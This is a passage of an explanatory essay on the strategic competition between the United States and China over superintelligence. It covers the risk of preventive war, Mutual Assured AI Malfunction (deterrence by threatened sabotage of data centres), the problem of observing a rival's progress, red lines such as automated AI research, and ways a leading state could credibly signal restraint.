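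Public models are also an incomplete guide to the American lead. Axios (November 2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones. The real lead may therefore be longer than it appears, unless Chinese laboratories are holding back equally strong models. Neither government can easily measure the lead. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI cannot be counted like aircraft or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments could reach different conclusions about who is ahead.

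### Would racing lead to war?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual case for racing to superintelligence is self-defeating. It assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about survival. But if both assumptions are true, a rival that saw an American project nearing success would have strong reason to attack it. This is an extreme form of the commitment problem, because the United States could not credibly promise to leave its rivals alone once they were defenceless.

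They see only three ways to race without a serious risk of such an attack, and find a problem with each:

- The rival might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then it would not be racing either, and the United States would have no need to hurry.
- The United States might keep its progress secret. That would be very hard, because a rival could watch its electricity use, construction, supply chains and researchers.
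- The rival might expect to win. But it would expect that only in a very close race, which would leave no time to make the AI safe.

Espionage creates a similar trap. The lead disappears if the rival can steal the leader's work, but the rival has more reason to attack if it cannot.

Katzke and Futerman suggest that a rival might sabotage data centres and chip factories or strike them with conventional rather than nuclear weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. In one war game they cite, states that had fallen behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

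Katzke and Futerman's conclusion depends on the assumption that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. If the losing state's nuclear weapons would survive, as still seems likely for Russia and China, that state would have less reason to risk a war beforehand. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge this, since they aim to show that anyone who uses the assumption to justify racing must also accept the danger of war.

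Rendall and colleagues question whether governments would behave so logically. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers without concrete evidence of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. They seem unlikely to attack another nuclear power over what looks like harmless research. Disbelief may therefore keep the peace for a while, though it also makes governments less careful about losing control. Nuclear restraint, by contrast, comes from understanding the stakes.

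Disbelief might also end suddenly. Rendall and colleagues think that a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba, if it became clear that its rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion. A government that realised this late would have a very strong motive for a preventive attack, because a huge shift in power would be only months away. It would also have almost no time to confirm that the shift was really coming.

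## Deterring an AI project by threatening sabotage

A last-minute attack on a rival's AI project might be less likely if both governments knew long in advance what would provoke one. In March 2025, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a way to arrange this in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, so it has less reason to try.

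### How MAIM would work

A state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, and might even find a way around nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that no American promise of peaceful use would reassure a rival such as Russia. Rivals would be just as alarmed if the developer lost control of the AI. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* quotes a passage from the original proposal in which a rival's survival is in danger whether or not the developer keeps control.

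Rivals also have the means to interfere. The most advanced AI needs data centres that are hard to build underground because they are so large and give off so much heat. According to *Data Center Warfare*, training a single model could soon take up to a gigawatt, enough to power a city. Most AI companies have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

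A government could respond to an AI project in escalating steps. It would begin by spying on the project. It could then secretly spoil a training run, the long computation that produces a new model, and after that openly launch cyberattacks on the data centres. The last step short of general war is a physical attack on the computers or, as Delaney describes it in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, on their energy supply.

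Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang offer much of this as a description. They think the great powers are already in this position, because sabotage is fairly easy and no great power would sit still while a rival took over. Their advice is about making the standoff safer:

- Governments should tell each other which AI activities would bring which response.
- They should build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people.
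- They should avoid protecting a project so heavily that it looks like preparation for a bid for dominance.
- They should develop ways to check on each other, such as confirming where chips are and letting AI systems help to inspect data centres.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that minimal versions of MAIM need no new treaty, but more stable versions include verification and enforcement. They also concede that escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and take no cooperative measures. So even the proposal's defenders do not expect the threat of sabotage to keep the peace for long without some agreement.

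### A threat to stop, not to punish

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked, but the two work quite differently.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the threat | To punish an attack afterwards | To stop a project before it succeeds |
| Trigger | A nuclear attack | Progress towards a threshold that nobody can locate in advance |
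| What has to stay vulnerable | Cities | AI projects |
| What the target can do afterwards | Little that it has not already done | Rebuild, hide the project or answer with force |

Hendrycks and Khoja think it is unhelpful to judge MAIM by the assumptions of nuclear deterrence. They compare it instead to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and intend it to last only some years, until states can move to something easier to verify. This is a reasonable defence of the concept, but the differences between MAIM and nuclear deterrence still affect how well the threat deters.

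Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argue that stopping an AI project costs a state about as much as having a rival destroy it, since it loses the project either way. If so, the state might as well try. A small calculation shows how serious this is. Let *V* be the value of getting superintelligence first, *K* the cost of the project, and *z* the chance that sabotage stops it. Trying is worth

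(1 − *z*)*V* − *K*

so the threat deters only if *z* > 1 − *K*/*V*. With *V* = 10 and *K* = 1, sabotage has to work nine times in ten. With *V* = 1,000 it has to work 999 times in 1,000. No intelligence agency could promise that.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state could threaten only especially dangerous methods instead of all AI development. Their main example is an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. Leaving a safer method open to the state lowers the *z* needed to deter it from the dangerous one. If slower, safer development that rivals would leave alone is worth 100, the state gives up the dangerous method when 1,000(1 − *z*) − 1 is less than 100, which requires a *z* of only about 0.9. But the state has to believe that its rivals will leave the slower project alone and are not secretly using the faster method themselves.

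They also point out that a determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research. That would slow a bid for dominance but might not prevent it.

### Judging how close a rival is

A government can carry out this threat in time only if it knows roughly how far its rival has got. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons to doubt that it would:

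- Chips, computing power and data centres are easier to watch than new algorithms, which may matter as much.
- A breakthrough could come too quickly for spies to understand it.
- The work is spread over many laboratories, including at least a dozen in the United States.
- Spying good enough to measure a rival's progress is also good enough to steal it, so the rival has reason to resist.

Arnold's main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American officials and many leading developers in January 2025. DeepSeek had built it with much less money and equipment than American companies used for their best models. R1 shows that a rival's efficiency can be hard to see from outside. It is weaker evidence that a state could miss a decisive breakthrough, because R1 was still catching up with American models.

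Missed warnings and false alarms are both dangerous. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in a given year that a rival is close to superintelligence. Suppose also that American intelligence agencies would detect a rival that was close four times in five, and would raise a false alarm one time in ten when the rival was not close. The chance of a correct alarm is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, and the chance of a false one is 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. About seven alarms in ten would therefore be false, and the agencies would still miss one real case in five.

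A frightened government might act on such an alarm anyway. If the rival's success would do it 1,000 units of harm, an attack with an even chance of preventing that success would avert 500 units on average when the breakthrough is real. If retaliation would do 100 units of harm, attacking is worthwhile once the probability of a real breakthrough exceeds 100/500, or 0.2, and after the alarm that probability is 0.3.

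Low-cost sabotage has a different problem. If a secret cyberattack would cost only 5 and had the same chance of success, the threshold would fall to 0.01, and the government would attack without waiting for an alarm. But a threat deters only if the other side can avoid the punishment by behaving well, so a state that expects sabotage whatever it does has no reason to hold back.

Arnold also fears a spiral in which each side attacks because it thinks the other is about to, as in Schelling's work on surprise attack. This danger seems smaller here than with vulnerable missiles. A state that destroys a rival's data centres is still exposed to sabotage in return, because the rival keeps its missiles and most of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Striking first would give more protection if the rival's AI had become its main cyberweapon.

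Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They expect MAIM to help by giving states a reason to accept inspections. But inspections would also show a rival what to attack. A state would accept them only if it valued the protection of a stable standoff more than the security of its own project, and a state that is ahead may not.

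### Where to draw the line

Some critics say that MAIM has no clear red lines, or acts that would definitely bring a response. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that one such act is an intelligence recursion, in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation without human help. They think sabotage would clearly be justified if a rival state were doing this.

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, so this line would come too late. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that if those projections are wrong, states could use inspections to agree on an earlier line. Suppose an intelligence agency needs three months to recognise a recursion and the government needs another month to decide. That leaves time to act if the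 recursion takes a year, but not if it takes three weeks. Since no one has observed a full recursion, a government choosing a line would have to allow for the faster case.

They also argue that red lines do not have to be exact. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has shut down the American power grid. Laws also influence what people do despite using inexact words such as "reasonable".

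The comparison with the power grid is only partly convincing. A national blackout is sudden and visible to everyone, whereas AI can take over research inside a company gradually, without any change that would be obvious to an outsider. Schelling thought that unwritten limits needed simple terms that both sides could recognise, such as a halt to all nuclear tests. "No fully autonomous AI research" is simple to say, but a foreign government would find it very hard to tell 90 per cent automation from 100 per cent.

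Talks could gradually clarify the line beyond which an AI project would trigger sabotage, and small acts of sabotage might show a state that it had crossed that line. But if those acts are secret, the target may mistake them for accidents rather than warnings.

### Whether sabotage would do more than delay

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford doubts that sabotage would be necessary, because China could probably steal American models and protect its nuclear forces well enough to retaliate after an AI-enabled attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursive self-improvement by AI could make even a lead of a few months decisive.

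Models are computer files, which makes them easy to steal but also makes sabotage less final. Destroying a data centre leaves copies of the model elsewhere intact, so the main loss is computing power. Suppose a project uses ten equal sites and an attack on each has a 0.8 chance of success. On average two sites survive, and with two sites, work that would have taken three months takes 15, a delay of a year. Destroying a single site that held everything would cause a longer delay, so a state that fears sabotage has a reason to spread its project across several sites.

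A year might be enough for Hendrycks and Khoja, who only want time to set up a verification system. But if the two governments do not negotiate in that time, the target is likely to return with a better-hidden project. The attacks on Iran, their own comparison, have followed this pattern so far. By late 2026 international inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites.

Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, his co-author on an earlier critique, also object that the victim of a cyberattack may not know who did it. Hendrycks and Khoja say this does not matter, because the risk of sabotage discourages a project whoever the saboteur is. They are right that a saboteur can stop a project anonymously, but the victim could then retaliate against the wrong country. If Russia secretly wrecked an American training run, for example, Washington might blame China.

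### Attacking a nuclear power's data centres

An attack on Iran carried no risk of nuclear retaliation, but an attack on China or the United States would carry that risk. Rehman and his RAND colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", and warn that poor intelligence could lead states to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defence. They expect opinion to change as governments understand the stakes, and note that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930.

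That may become the general view, but the target will decide whether to retaliate based on its own view. American officials who believed their companies were curing diseases and protecting the country would see the bombing of a data centre in Texas as an attack on the United States. Both sides could think they were defending themselves.

Hendrycks and Khoja also say that countries with weak AI industries, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leader's work. Under MAIM, such a state has a less destructive option, as long as its saboteurs can reach the project. This is probably the best argument for leaving data centres exposed.

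Some American analysts have begun to consider attacks on China's projects. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, supposes that AGI is about to arrive or already exists, without predicting that it will. It divides the contest into four phases:

1. The United States and China are both pursuing AGI.
2. One of them is on the verge of getting it.
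3. One has it and the other does not.
4. Both have it.

A state might use force in the second or third phase. According to the study, these phases could blur together if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight, which is the same problem as Arnold's.

The study's executive summary recommends an exercise to test "when and how the United States might intervene" to stop China, and does not mention bombing. It also recommends preparing to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first, tracking progress more closely, and putting AGI on the agenda of talks with Beijing.

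Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reports that Stokes wants the United States to prepare for action against Chinese AI, up to military strikes on data centres. Stokes writes that a state that had fallen behind could try physical infiltration or cyberattacks, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He notes that conventional weapons could destroy data centres, but considers bombing them a major threshold that neither country has crossed with the other. He also says that planners would have to weigh the risk of a general war, and that American agencies should start working out what intelligence would justify such an attack.

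Data centres have already become targets in an ordinary war. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Neither country has nuclear weapons, so the attacks are weak evidence of what China or the United States would do.

Another of the study's findings weakens the case for attacking at all. CNAS concludes that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into useful and affordable military or economic power, and might fail. China's AI industry is also less focused on AGI than Silicon Valley is. If that is right, the United States could wait longer before using force and respond to what China did with AGI rather than to its existence.

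Stokes discusses what the United States might do if it fell behind, but China is currently behind in the most advanced models. Chinese planners who reasoned the same way would already be considering sabotage of American data centres.

### Can the leader reassure everyone else?

A state that is ahead could instead try to make its rivals less afraid. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that Hendrycks and Khoja dismiss trust between rivals without asking whether a state could build it deliberately. The paper considers how the United States could show, by its own actions, that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, which the paper calls "trampling", even if it could do so easily.

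Restraint is supposed to serve American interests because a preventive war with China would be extremely damaging even if the United States won. Patell and Guest note that at some points in the Cold War the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best chance of winning. They argue only that restraint deserves comparison with other policies, not that it is the best one.

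The commitment problem is now at its worst, for two reasons. First, the United States would have to show how it will behave after its power has grown enormously, when the pressures that restrain it today may be gone. Second, a president who sincerely intends to leave China alone may change his mind once domination is within reach, and his successors may not share his intention.

States normally make promises believable by attaching costs to them. Patell and Guest go through four kinds:

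| Kind of cost | Example | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Money spent now, whatever happens later | An aggressive state is at least as willing to pay |
| Instalment | Upkeep the state will owe later, whatever it does | The same |
| Tied hands | A public promise that would be embarrassing to break | A dominant state may not care about its reputation |
| Reducible | Assets that a state gets back only if it keeps its word | Domination may be worth more than the assets |

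Sunk costs fail to signal restraint because an aggressive United States would gain more from sending the signal than a restrained one. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 50 to a restrained United States. An aggressive one gains the same 50 and also a chance to dominate the world, worth 1,000. If the signal costs 40, both will pay for it, and China learns nothing about which one it faces. If the signal costs 60, only the aggressive one will pay.

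With a public promise, by contrast, a state faces a penalty only if it breaks the promise. To restrain the aggressive United States in this example, that penalty would have to exceed 1,000. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if the country seemed to gain. Other countries might no longer be able to punish the United States. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, since a government may prefer being admired to ruling as a tyrant, but that it is probably too small to make the promise convincing by itself.

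They find reducible costs more promising. The United States could place valuable assets in escrow, where another party would hold them and return them only if the United States kept its word. Scale is again a problem, because assets worth a tenth of today's national income would be worth only a hundredth of national income if AI made the economy ten times larger. The holder would also have to be safe from the United States, which could perhaps just take its assets back if it had a decisive advantage.

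A stronger approach would make trampling impossible. The United States could build AI systems that cannot or will not design decisive weapons, which Patell and Guest call a *foreclosure guarantee*. A weaker version would be for a company to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into its model specification, the document that sets out how its AI should behave.

A full guarantee is well beyond current technology. Developers cannot yet make AI reliably refuse requests, and users often find ways round the limits. A harmless-looking system might still make scientific discoveries with military uses, or help build a successor without the same limits. China would have to check every powerful American system it knew about and satisfy itself that there were no secret ones. Special chips might enforce some limits but could take several years to develop.

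The promise would also have to cover private companies. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated its abilities as part of American state power.

None of these signals would reassure a government that was certain the United States would soon have a decisive advantage and wanted to use it. Real governments are less certain, and Patell and Guest argue that this makes reassurance much easier. Suppose China sees a 50 per cent chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would be the one to get it, and a 40 per cent chance that the United States would then dominate China. The overall chance of domination is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.10. If China would lose 1,000 units from domination and 80 from a preventive war that was sure to prevent it, China attacks when that chance is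 above 0.08. If signals lowered the 40 per cent to 20 per cent, the overall chance would fall to 0.05, and China would wait.

But the first two figures could rise as AI improves. If both reached 0.9, the danger would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or about 0.16, and the same signals would no longer be enough. Imperfect reassurance is therefore most useful early, when an attack is least likely anyway.

Leaving data centres exposed, as proposed under MAIM, may be more convincing than any of the promises. The leader sacrifices some security, a rival can see that it has done so, and the exposure lets the rival act if the leader breaks its word. This safeguard stops working once the leader's AI can protect the data centres, so the rival has to decide whether to attack before then.
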